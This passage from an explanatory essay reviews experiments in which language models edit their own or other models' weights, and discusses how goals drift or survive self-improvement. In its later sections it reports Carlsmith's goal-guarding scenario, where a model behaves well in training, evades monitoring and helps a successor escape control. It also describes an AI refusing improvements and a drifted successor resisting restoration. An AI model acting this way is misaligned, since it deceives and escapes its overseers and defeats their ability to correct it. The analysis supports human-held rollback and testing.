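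Yang and colleagues measured only facts and task accuracy, so their method may also shift values, as ROME did in Pope and colleagues' experiment. A fairer test would be to teach the same facts to two copies of one model, one by ROME and one by localized fine-tuning, and compare their free-form answers on the Persona prompts. If both copies drifted equally, the likely cause would be the new facts, but if the fine-tuned copy drifted less, it would be ROME's formula.

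## Models that rewrite weights, including their own

In the edits described so far, a person chose what to change and a formula determined the new weights. In the autumn of 2026, several research groups let language models do both. The developer in the running example has no formula for making a model better at mathematics, but a capable language model might devise an edit by studying where that model fails. A model that edits itself also closely resembles the agent in Omohundro's argument, which would want to keep its goals as it improved itself.

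### Editing another model's weights

The work began on 2 November 2026 with a blog post by Takehi and colleagues, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They define weight-space programming as a language model reading and writing a network's weights directly, without gradients. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) summarises their results. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could name the game that a small network had learned to play, and it wrote game-playing networks from scratch. It also raised the score of a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing only 0.016% of the model's weights. The edited model also followed instructions better, so the edit apparently did no widespread damage, though following instructions is more a skill than a value.

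The edit removed a single direction from two layers. An edit of this kind has the form

W′ = W − αuuᵀW,

where u is a vector of length one. It shrinks the part of the layer's output that points along u by the fraction α and leaves the rest alone. The change has rank one, like ROME's edit.

The Qwen model often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens, which is an unusually easy fault to fix. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, re-ran the edit and got 49.5%, but found that the unedited model failed to finish its answer to about 90% of questions. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, cite a critic who found that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, and who attributes it to breaking these loops, with no improvement in mathematical ability.

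Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiments on writing weights. Takehi and colleagues had reported that a network Astra wrote to play Breakout, a simple video game, scored 517. In three new runs, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Its networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game averaged 515, so it was not reproducing a network it had memorised. These networks are close to ordinary programs. Two language models translated one back into Python code that chose the same move in each of 49,189 game states.

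Anyone can read the policy of such a network and copy it into a successor, which is roughly how Omohundro expected self-improving agents to make their goals explicit. But this only works for tasks that a short program can solve. Astra's networks recognised about 50% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 97% for a trained network and 82% for simply comparing each image with the average image of each digit. A preference for explaining is probably also hard to capture in a short program, unlike playing Breakout.

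Reading weights could also help preserve goals if it let a model detect drift in a successor before anyone ran it. So far this has only partly worked. In Goworek and colleagues' tests, Astra picked out a small language model that someone had sabotaged during training in 10 of 10 runs, and one sabotaged by later training in 7 of 10, but it never described the bad behaviour or found what triggered it. In Takehi and colleagues' experiments, the model could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, though it could after inspecting their attention patterns.

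Ahmed found that Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, relied on its memory of well-known datasets when it interpreted image classifiers. When Ahmed changed the order of one classifier's outputs, the model still grouped the outputs correctly, but it named them in the usual order and misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted. An auditor that relies on memory in this way might report the preference it expects to find in a successor, whether or not the successor has it.

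### A model that edits and tests itself

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had models edit themselves. Their main subject was a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, and a session in the later version of the experiment went as follows:

1. The model answers 256 practice problems in mathematics and receives the graded answers.
2. It then takes one action per turn. It can run code that reads or changes its weights, answer practice problems, or read its hidden states, the vectors that one layer passes to the next. The software blocks gradients and optimizers.
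3. It tests an edit by answering the same problems with and without it, using the same seeds.
4. Once it has settled on an edit, the software tests that edit on 256 reserved problems. The model receives the result and either submits the edit or withdraws it.

In the paired test, let dᵢ be the change in the share of correct answers to problem i. With m problems, the estimated gain and its standard error are

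δ = (1/m) Σ dᵢ and SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) ).

Because both versions answer the same problems, differences in difficulty between problems largely cancel out.

Each edit goes into a copy, so the unedited model stays in control throughout the session. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent similarly evaluates a possible successor before handing over control. But the 27B model evaluates its successor by its mathematics scores. The task rules out one shortcut, stopping thinking early regardless of the problem, but does not test values.

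| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems | Decision | Gain on 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +0.5 |
| 2 | One direction subtracted five times over in layer 63 | +6.6 | Submitted | +4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | Withdrawn | – |
| 5 | Decay rate changed in one layer | +0.2 | Withdrawn | – |
| 6 | Decay rate changed in nine layers | +0.2 | Withdrawn | – |
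| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +6.6 |

The best edit raised accuracy on the unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8% by changing a bias that affects how quickly certain layers lose information from earlier text. It also cut the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1%, so much of the gain probably came from finishing more answers. Out of 3,920 answers, 439 were right only with the edit and 182 only without it. The net gain therefore included many losses, though some of those 182 answers would have changed anyway because the model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

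Over the eight sessions, the accuracy of the model in use rose and never fell, as Fan and colleagues emphasise, but the order of the sessions helped. Every session started from the original weights, and the check compared each edit with the original model, not with the edit then in use. If session 1 had come last, its edit would have replaced the one from session 8, and accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 57.8%. The sessions are eight attempts at a first edit, so they cannot show whether drift builds up when a model edits itself repeatedly.

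One of the model's earlier edits is more relevant to the running example. The model had concluded from its unfinished answers that it was "too verbose". It averaged its hidden states over 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, computed the direction from one average to the other, and removed 5% of that direction from layer 8. Accuracy on the unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. A model with a preference for explaining also writes longer answers, so weakening a direction associated with length could weaken that preference too. The tests would not detect this change because they grade only the final answer.

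Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2B model never made an edit. The 4B model changed up to 240 weight tensors (named arrays of weights), solved no problems in any test of its edits, and withdrew them all at the end. The 9B model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%, and every answer was garbled text that ran to the token limit. It had run 18 paired tests, but only on a few problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not detect a loss of accuracy. A developer checking whether an edit preserved a preference could make the same mistake by testing only on prompts that never bring the preference out.

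The choice of comparison matters too. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues used noise to overwrite eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27B model, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. They then had the undamaged model repair the copy without access to the original weights. The model found that the largest weight in the damaged matrix was 1,397 times the median, while the ratio was at most 162 in the other matrices it examined. It capped the extreme values in the damaged matrix and 19 others. This raised accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original.

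Capping only the damaged matrix would have brought accuracy back to 55.0%. Changing the 19 healthy matrices as well lowered accuracy by 22 points, but the repair still passed its tests easily because they compared it with the broken copy. Someone who edits a model to restore a preference should compare the result with both the version being repaired and the last version known to have that preference.

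The repaired rows had almost nothing in common with the original ones (a cosine similarity of 0.002). The repair also restored most of the copy's accuracy on image tasks, although the model had tested it only on text. So, at least for skills, a network can recover much of its old behaviour without recovering the weights it lost.

### When the edited model proposes the next edit

Ling and colleagues had a model edit itself repeatedly, letting the changes accumulate. They used the same 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model that was improved in Takehi and colleagues' experiment. The model chooses one or two tensors from a list, receives statistics and sample values, and proposes a change, such as multiplying a block of weights by a number. A fixed program tests the change on two batches of practice questions. It keeps the change if the total number of correct answers rises enough and the number for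 each batch doesn't fall. The edited model then proposes the next change.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 11.8% to 62.2% in the best of many runs, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.0% to 32.2% in its best run. Runs that Ling and colleagues had picked in advance gained an average of 24.7 percentage points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500. One of the successful models differed from the original in only 16 numbers.

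The model's edits seem to reflect little understanding of what they would do. For the key edit behind its best first-stage result on GSM8K, the model's explanation was that someone had mistakenly multiplied the weights by −1.9795 and that the edit would undo this, but the edit multiplied them by about that number. Its explanation for another successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from an answer to a practice question. The location of the edits also depended on the order in which the layers were listed. When they were listed from first to last, 62% of valid edits were in the first layer, compared with 2.9% when the order was random.

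Ling and colleagues also replaced the editor with a random number generator. With the list in random order, the best model from random search scored 32.8% on GSM8K and the best self-edited one 31.9%. They did not try random search with the ordered list that produced the 62.2% result. On MATH-500, random search found no improvement with the same budget, while self-editing reached 17.3%, so the model's proposals were better than random ones there. Updating the editor along with the solver had no clear benefit over keeping the editor's original weights.

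Under the random-order interface, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on separate validation questions. Edits could pass by chance, because they needed only one extra correct answer on each of two batches of 32 questions. If an edit has no real effect, each batch's score is equally likely to rise or fall, so, ignoring ties, a quarter of such edits would improve both batches and pass. Slightly harmful edits would pass somewhat less often. Larger batches helped, but on the competition problems a third of the rounds that kept an edit still lowered validation accuracy.

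If a test this small often passes edits that reduce the skill it measures, it gives even less protection to a preference it doesn't measure.

### A rule for keeping old abilities

A better filter would test old abilities directly. *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with such a filter. In this system, Claude Opus 5.5 writes a program p that reads a network's weights W and some information I about a new task, then computes new weights W′ = p(W, I). The networks include image classifiers, a small command translator and a navigation policy.

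Each candidate program gets two scores. S_new is the number of new-task inputs the edit fixes minus the number it breaks, and S_old is the same count for old inputs. The rule discards every candidate with S_old below −20 on 4,000 ordinary images, a net loss of more than 0.5%, and keeps the remaining candidate with the highest sum of the two scores. If none qualifies, the network stays unchanged.

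Li and colleagues applied the same rule to eight fine-tuning methods, with the same 128 labelled images and the same number of checks. The table shows the gain in accuracy on distorted images plus the change on ordinary ones, in percentage points. The brackets in the last column show the change on ordinary images alone.

| Network and distortion | Weight program | Best fine-tuning under the rule | Best fine-tuning without the rule |
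|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, noise | +32.8 | +22.8 | +29.1 (−2.0) |
| Small vision transformer, low contrast | +16.5 | +7.9 | +7.9 (−0.3) |
| ResNet-18, noise | +35.2 | +9.5 | +30.2 (−2.2) |
| ResNet-18, low contrast | +21.3 | +10.0 | +26.7 (−2.3) |

The programs did best when the rule was strict. When Li and colleagues allowed a loss of two points on ordinary images, fine-tuning overtook the program in two of these four cases. With 4,096 labelled images of each kind instead of 64, full fine-tuning also matched the program on noise in the vision transformer under the strict rule. Part of the programs' advantage may therefore come from Claude's prior knowledge of image noise, which gradient descent would have to learn from a few examples.

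The noise program for the vision transformer protected old behaviour by applying its correction mainly to noisy patches of an image. It turned little-used units into gates, one of which opened on 99.5% of noisy patches and only 0.5% of clean ones. When Li and colleagues held the gates open, accuracy on ordinary images fell by five points. ROME's edit has no gate, so it affects every input in proportion to that input's overlap with the key. If the developer's edit acted only on mathematics problems, it would be much less likely to disturb a preference that shows up in conversation.

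Changing fewer weights did not by itself preserve more of what a network could already do. A program changed 257 weights in the command translator so that it could combine a new verb with familiar words, which raised accuracy from 0% to 99.8%. Fine-tuning on examples generated from the same grammar changed 152,718 weights and reached 99.6%. Neither method affected accuracy on old commands.

The rule protects only what it tests. The low-contrast program for the vision transformer passed it, yet it lowered accuracy on 12 of 25 distorted versions of the test set, compared with 2 for fine-tuning. (The noise program harmed none, while its fine-tuned counterpart harmed 6.)

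A more worrying failure occurred when Li and colleagues applied two programs in turn. They gave the vision transformer the noise correction, then applied a contrast program written for the original network. The contrast program searched for units that were idle on ordinary images and reused two that now held the noise correction. This broke the network's answers to 1,224 of 4,000 noisy images. When Claude wrote six new contrast programs for the edited network, with added checks on noise, all of them left the noise correction nearly intact.

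A rarely used goal could be lost in the same way. The model in the earlier example gives plain recommendations when a user is in danger, and that behavior might depend on units that do nothing in ordinary conversation. An editor looking for spare capacity would see those units as unused.

Li and colleagues also tried to move edits between networks trained from different seeds. Copying the changed weights produced no gain on average, as expected from permutation symmetry. Rerunning the program on each new network, with 64 labelled examples from that network, produced between 83% and 110% of the original gain. Copying did work for networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, where it produced 87% and 96% of the gain from rerunning. A developer who retrains from a random start might therefore be able to restore a preference by rerunning the procedure that installed it, provided the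 procedure can find the right place in the new network.

### Understanding or search with a filter

None of these experiments measured values. Fan et al. and Ling et al. counted correct and unfinished answers, and the networks in Li et al. are too simple to have values worth testing. Ling et al. acknowledge that self-editing may introduce behaviours that a mathematics test doesn't measure. Without tests of values, the best reason to expect a preference to survive editing would be that the editor understood what it was changing.

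Some evidence suggests that some models understood what they were editing. The 27B model measured differences in its hidden states before it edited them, while the 4B and 9B models mostly added random noise. In *WeightCode*, removing the gates returned the network to its original accuracy, so the gates caused the improvement. Access to the weights also helped. When Claude had the examples and checks but no weight values or network outputs, its noise program gained 10.8 points instead of 31.8.

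A useful edit doesn't prove that the model that made it understood the network. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) replaced the language model with a fixed procedure. The procedure first compares each matrix's largest weight with its median, which is how Fan and colleagues' 27B model found the damage in its copy. It then chooses an edit, tests it on the task and on old abilities, and restores the old weights if the edit fails. The procedure scored 83.3% at choosing the kind of edit to apply, compared with 33.3% for a 27B language model with the same tools. Fan and colleagues compared models of different sizes but did not compare their 27B model with random search, so it is hard to tell how much of its success came from its measurements and how much came from testing several edits and keeping the best.

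One of Yao's edits shows that some protection is possible without much understanding. It makes a model more likely to stop when its reasoning becomes repetitive, by adding a multiple γ of a vector d to the weights w that score the token for ending the reasoning. The procedure requires d·μ = 0 for a few average hidden states μ from normal reasoning and final answers. Then

(w + γd)·μ = w·μ,

so the score doesn't change at those averages, though it can change for individual states around them. A developer could add averages from conversations about explaining and recommending to the protected set without knowing how the network represents the preference.

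Training is also a kind of search, filtered by reward or error, and it doesn't need anyone to understand the network either. For preserving goals, training and filtered edits differ mainly in how they treat behaviour that no test covers.

The earlier network returns 2x₁ + 3x₂. If the task requires a first weight of 2.5 and x₂ is zero in every test, gradient descent again leaves the second weight at 3. An editor could propose (2.5, −3), which scores the same as (2.5, 3). A filter based on test scores would accept either, even though (2.5, −3) reverses the network's response to x₂.

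## Choosing a method when goals must be kept

If an AI had its own goals and understood how easily a test can miss a change in them, it would have reason to be careful about improving itself, and perhaps not to do it at all.

### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

In a paper drafted in May 2023 and published a year later, Salib argued that an AI has reason to refuse to build a more capable AI or become one. People worry that an AI more capable than they are could have goals that conflict with theirs, and an AI facing this choice should have the same worry.

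Salib calls the original AI1 and the improved version AI2. Suppose training rewarded AI1 for making paper clips, and AI1 came to value bending metal into the shape of a clip. AI1 then trains AI2 with the same reward code, and AI2 comes to value casting clips because casting earns more reward than bending. AI2 is an improvement by the standard of the reward code, but by AI1's standard it is a dangerous failure, because it will use up metal on something AI1 doesn't care about. To prevent this, AI1 would have to find its preference for bending in its own weights and copy it into AI2, but it can't read those weights any better than its developers can.

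The same could happen if AI1 trained its own weights further and became AI2. Some readers of an early version questioned whether an AI that modifies itself faces this problem. Salib replied on the AI Alignment Forum that the changed AI may not share the original's goals in either case, and revised the draft to say so. The published paper sets questions of identity aside and argues that AI1 should neither create nor become AI2 if AI2 would have the wrong goals.

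Salib's argument seems right, but two methods can both be risky without being equally risky. In Chen and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning on a puzzle didn't lower a model's conversation score. Chang and colleagues found that models with different pre-training seeds agreed less about which requests to refuse. Salib's argument therefore gives little support to the view that the choice of method makes no difference.

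Salib also argues that recognising the danger is easier than building a better AI, which is in turn easier than giving that AI chosen goals. Salib therefore predicts that AIs of roughly human ability would recognise the danger before they could remove it, and would prefer to stop improving until they could. This assumes that AIs care whether their later versions share their goals. One forum reply to a question from truepath, in *truepath's shortform*, points out that an AI may not mind much. AIs that don't mind would improve sooner than those that do. The prediction also assumes that AIs can choose whether to improve. In the experiments where models edited their own weights, researchers had set them the task, so those edits are weak evidence about what a model would choose.

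### Improvements that leave the weights alone

An AI can become more capable without changing any weights, by running more copies of itself, moving to faster chips or using better tools.

Salib worries that a large group of an AI's copies may behave in ways that no single copy intends, as companies and governments do. Salib also expects goals that refer to the AI itself to be common, because reward code has to credit a network for what it does itself. Credit for every paper clip made anywhere in the world would teach it very little. Such goals turn copies into competitors, though how much this matters depends on the goal. Copies that each prefer explaining concepts, for example, needn't get in one another's way. An AI could also delete each copy after its task and forbid copies from copying themselves, which would leave conflicts little time to develop.

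Faster chips seem safer still, and Salib grants that the risk is fairly low. The remaining worry is that a mind running much faster faces different tradeoffs and favors different strategies, so its priorities might change too. Something similar happens on a small scale in existing models. When Kaplan switched off one model's reasoning, its answers changed although its weights stayed the same. Keeping the weights preserves whatever dispositions they hold, but new running conditions can still change how those dispositions affect behavior.

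In reply to readers who raised such cases, petersalib suggested counting as self-improvement only changes that could plausibly alter an AI's goals in unplanned ways. This makes the argument easier to defend but less interesting, since few people would dispute that an AI has reason to avoid such changes. The argument then depends on how much an AI could improve without them. Salib thought the improvements less likely to alter goals were probably also the weaker ones, but he was tentative and gave no measurements.

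### Whether the problem is easier for an AI

*Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM*, a forum thread, asks much the same question as Salib ("FOOM" is slang for very rapid self-improvement). One reply argues that aligning a successor should be much easier for an AI than for people, because much of the human difficulty comes from giving goals to a mind quite unlike a human one. It adds that an AI could inspect itself more deeply than people can, and could experiment on copies. The reply to truepath also tentatively suggests that alignment is easier when extending one's own abilities than when creating a new kind of mind.

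Two similar training processes will probably produce minds more like each other than like a human mind, so an AI that retrained from a random start might by default come closer to its own goals than people training an AI would come to theirs. Evidence from different random seeds gives this some support, because broad preferences recur across runs and even across companies. But the resulting goals may still not be close enough, because a new run is least likely to reproduce a goal that training hardly distinguished from its alternatives, such as bending rather than casting.

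An AI also starts with its values already in place, so it might improve only the parts of itself that don't affect them. In the discussion under *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement*, one reader claims that such parts are much easier to find than the values' exact location. Another asks how anyone could find them without knowing where the values are. The AI can partly solve this by changing something in a copy of itself and observing whether the copy's choices change. However, this reveals only the effects that the AI tests for. For example, the contrast program in *WeightCode* reused units that were idle on ordinary images, which broke the network's answers to noisy ones.

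### How much risk is worth taking

The same reply in *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* adds that an AI might accept some loss of its goals in return for more power to pursue the rest. That makes refusal a matter of expected value. Let V₀ be what the AI would achieve unchanged, V what a successor with the same goals would achieve, p the chance that the goals survive, and L the damage that a successor with different goals would do. The AI should accept the change if

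pV − (1 − p)L > V₀.

The figures below are invented, but they show how the best choice depends on L.

| Option | V | p | Expected value if L = 0 | If L = 100 | If L = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| More copies and faster chips | 20 | 99% | 19.8 | 18.8 | 14.8 |
| Further training | 50 | 90% | 45 | 35 | −5 |
| New network from a random start | 100 | 40% | 40 | −20 | −260 |

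Further training is best when a successor with different goals would do little or moderate damage, and copies are best when it would do a lot. Refusing every improvement becomes the best choice only when L reaches about 980. Testing new networks can matter more than the choice of method. If the AI could test them well enough to raise p from 40% to 80%, a random start would be worth 60 at L = 100, more than further training.

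The AI's goal also matters. Carlsmith's *Adequate future empowerment* contrasts an AI that wants as many paper clips as possible with one that wants to make at least one. The contrast is about seeking power, but it applies equally to self-improvement. The first AI could gain enormously from a more capable successor, so it might accept a small chance of success. The second has almost nothing to gain because it can already make its paper clip.

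### What small steps make possible

An AI or a developer could also go slowly, making one small change at a time and undoing any that moved the goals.

An unexpected difference is easier to notice after a small change, because the old and new versions still answer most prompts in nearly the same way. Retraining from a random start introduces many differences that don't matter, and these could hide a change in the preference for explaining.

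Small steps also make a fault easier to trace. Suppose a developer has saved all 100 versions from a series of updates and finds that the last one no longer prefers to explain. Testing the version halfway through shows which half contains the fault, and repeating this finds the step responsible in about seven tests. This works if one step did the damage and no later step repaired it. If every step did a little damage, the search finds only the point where the total damage became large enough to fail the test.

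Restoring a saved version undoes the fault but also loses every improvement made since. Removing only the faulty step would keep those improvements, and for a rank-one edit this takes a single subtraction. But later steps may have built on the removed one, and nobody has tested the resulting network.

An AI that accepts only small changes may also have to give up some improvements that training from scratch would bring. Ash and Adams's warm-started image classifiers, which began training from earlier weights, did worse than ones trained from scratch, and the settings that closed the gap erased most of those earlier weights.

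### How small changes add up

A hundred harmless steps can add up to a harmful change. Let each step move some measure of the AI's values by a vector of length 0.01. If all the steps point in the same direction, the total is 1.0. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. In general, n steps of length s with an average cosine c between pairs of steps (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) give a total length of

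√( ns² + n(n − 1)cs² ).

| Average cosine between steps | Total after 100 steps | First step at which the total passes 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 7 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 6 |

If the steps tend even slightly to point the same way, the total more than triples. Such a tendency is likely when the same process chooses every step. For example, the 27-billion-parameter model in Fan and colleagues' experiment judged itself too verbose and removed 5% of a direction associated with unfinished answers. If it did this 20 times to the same direction in the same layer, only 36% would remain.

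Suppose a check rejects any change greater than 0.05. If it compares each version with the one before, it accepts all 100 steps in every row of the table, because each step is a change of only 0.01. If it compares each version with the original, it stops the series at the step shown in the last column.

Adding up the measurements from each step doesn't solve this. Suppose 30 updates each lower the preference for explaining by one percentage point, taking it from 90% to 60% in total. The KL divergence between the first version and the second is about 0.0005, and the divergences for all 30 updates add up to about 0.009. The divergence between the first version and the last is 0.23, about 25 times that sum. For small changes, KL divergence behaves like the square of a distance, so dividing a change into many steps makes the sum much smaller.

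A large drop from the original network's score takes fewer answers to detect than a small one. If the difference must be twice its standard error, a developer needs roughly 7,500 independent answers from each version to detect a drop from 90% to 89%, but only 15 from each to detect a drop from 90% to 60%.

A strict limit on distance from the original will eventually block changes that everyone wants. A developer might then accept a new version as the reference after a more thorough review. This makes the drift so far part of the standard for judging later versions, so it should be a deliberate decision, not an automatic result of passing the last test.

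### Repeated improvement in theory and in an experiment

An AI that makes the comparison itself may also be slightly careless about which changes it accepts. Tětek and colleagues found that worst-case losses for such an agent can grow exponentially, and faster the more heavily it discounts the future. With the same tolerance as before, ε = 0.01, an agent with γ = 0.5 could lose everything it values by step 9. Raising γ to 0.99 would delay this worst case until step 918 but wouldn't prevent it.

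Wrong beliefs are less dangerous because the losses they cause don't compound. At γ = 0.9, a perfect optimiser whose beliefs about the world are wrong by up to 0.01 can lose about 1.65 out of a possible 10. A wrong discount factor doesn't cause growing losses either. In both cases, the perfect optimiser never knowingly accepts a successor that is even slightly worse. The model assumes that no outsider can correct the agent, and Tětek and colleagues treat their result as an argument for more research on letting people correct AI systems.

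In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured drift over repeated rounds of improvement. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model 189 tasks, with up to 20 cycles per task. In each cycle, the model answered, the system graded the answer, and the grades went into a prompt asking for a better answer. The prompt changed between cycles, but the paper describes no weight updates.

Their drift index is a weighted average of differences in meaning, vocabulary, layout and the spread of responses. It compares each version with the first one, so it can detect a large total change even when the change in each cycle is small. They set a threshold of 0.44 using 18 trial tasks.

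| Tasks | Gain in quality | Average drift | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 18.3% | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 16.8% | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 3.8% | 0.354 | 170 |

On average, drift rose at first and levelled off after three to five cycles. It trended upward in 68 tasks and was flat or falling in the other 121. Most of the gains came early, and Sahoo and colleagues suggest stopping after five to seven cycles.

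The experiment is better evidence for the design, which uses a fixed reference and a stopping rule, than for the claim that goals survived. The procedure stopped a task when its drift passed the threshold, which partly explains why the averages stayed below it. There was no comparison run without the safeguards, so we can't tell how much drift they prevented. The paper also gives two incompatible figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%. The most serious problem is that the index measures how much the meaning of answers changes, so it must count some corrections as drift, and it would miss a change of goals that left these answers the same.

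### When the next model starts afresh

Careful updates protect a goal only in models descended from the same weights. Carlsmith describes a case where this isn't enough. Suppose GPT-6 wants to make some data structure X and keeps this goal by behaving well in training, as the goal-guarding hypothesis predicts. Neither GPT-6 nor GPT-7, released a year later, can escape the developer's control, but GPT-8, released the year after that, will be able to. GPT-6's good behaviour leads to X being made only if GPT-8 also cares about X, and preserving the goal through GPT-6's own training does nothing to ensure that.

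GPT-6 might help train GPT-7, as AI systems increasingly do such work. To make GPT-7 care about X, GPT-6 would need to know how, have an opportunity, and avoid detection while its developer monitors and continues to train it. GPT-7 would have to manage the same with GPT-8. If each handover had a 30% chance of success, the goal would have a 9% chance of reaching GPT-8.

The exception is when similar architectures and training tend to produce models that care about X, because GPT-8 will then care about X whatever GPT-6 does. Carlsmith notes that GPT-6 might then work to help GPT-8 escape, but that its behaviour in training would no longer preserve the goal.

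Ordinary developers could face the same risk if they fine-tune one model for a year with excellent checks and then replace it with a network trained from random weights. The preference for explaining would have survived every update but could still be lost in the replacement. Nothing from the earlier updates carries over automatically, so someone has to decide to preserve the preference. Distilling the old model's answers into the new one would help, as would running the old tests on it.

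### Who should hold the old version and the test

A saved copy is useful only if someone wants to restore it, and an AI whose goals had shifted probably wouldn't. As petersalib put it, the successor would want to preserve its own goals for the same reason the original wanted to preserve the old ones. If the developer's model cared about its preferences, a version that explained 60% of the time would have no more reason to go back to 90% than the 90% version had to move to 60%.

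A reader in the discussion under *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement* says that every change in their own beliefs or values feels like getting closer to the truth. An AI might not react this way if it valued staying faithful to its earlier goals, but that value would also have to survive the change. An AI would also want to undo changes that damaged its abilities, since those are a loss whatever its goals are.

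Someone or something that the change doesn't affect should therefore hold the power to reverse it. One candidate is the old version. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the unedited model stayed in control while it tested an edited copy. The old version has the right goals for the job but is less capable than its successor, so it may miss faults that the successor could find or hide. The new version is more capable but stands to gain from passing the test. A fixed program gains nothing from the result, but it checks only what its programmer thought of.

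A developer can have the old model propose test prompts and compare the two models' answers, while people keep the old weights and some of the prompts where the new model can't reach them. People should also decide before the change what result would make them restore the old version, because afterwards a capable model with different goals could argue, perhaps sincerely, that the difference was an improvement.

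Sahoo and colleagues recommend saving every version, letting people stop the process from outside, and having them review it every 10 to 20 cycles. Whether those reviews are frequent enough depends on the size of the steps. In the example above, steps that all pointed the same way passed the limit at step 6.

An AI may also want the test to protect the goals it has, when its developer wants to protect the goals it was supposed to have. If training gave the AI bad goals, a reliable test for drift would help to keep them. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their index can't reveal whether the first version was already misaligned. Leaving the AI to correct itself is unlikely to help. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that turning completely alien goals into ones compatible with human flourishing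 may be about as hard as building a new aligned AI from scratch. Developers who control the test therefore also need to be able to change which goals it protects.
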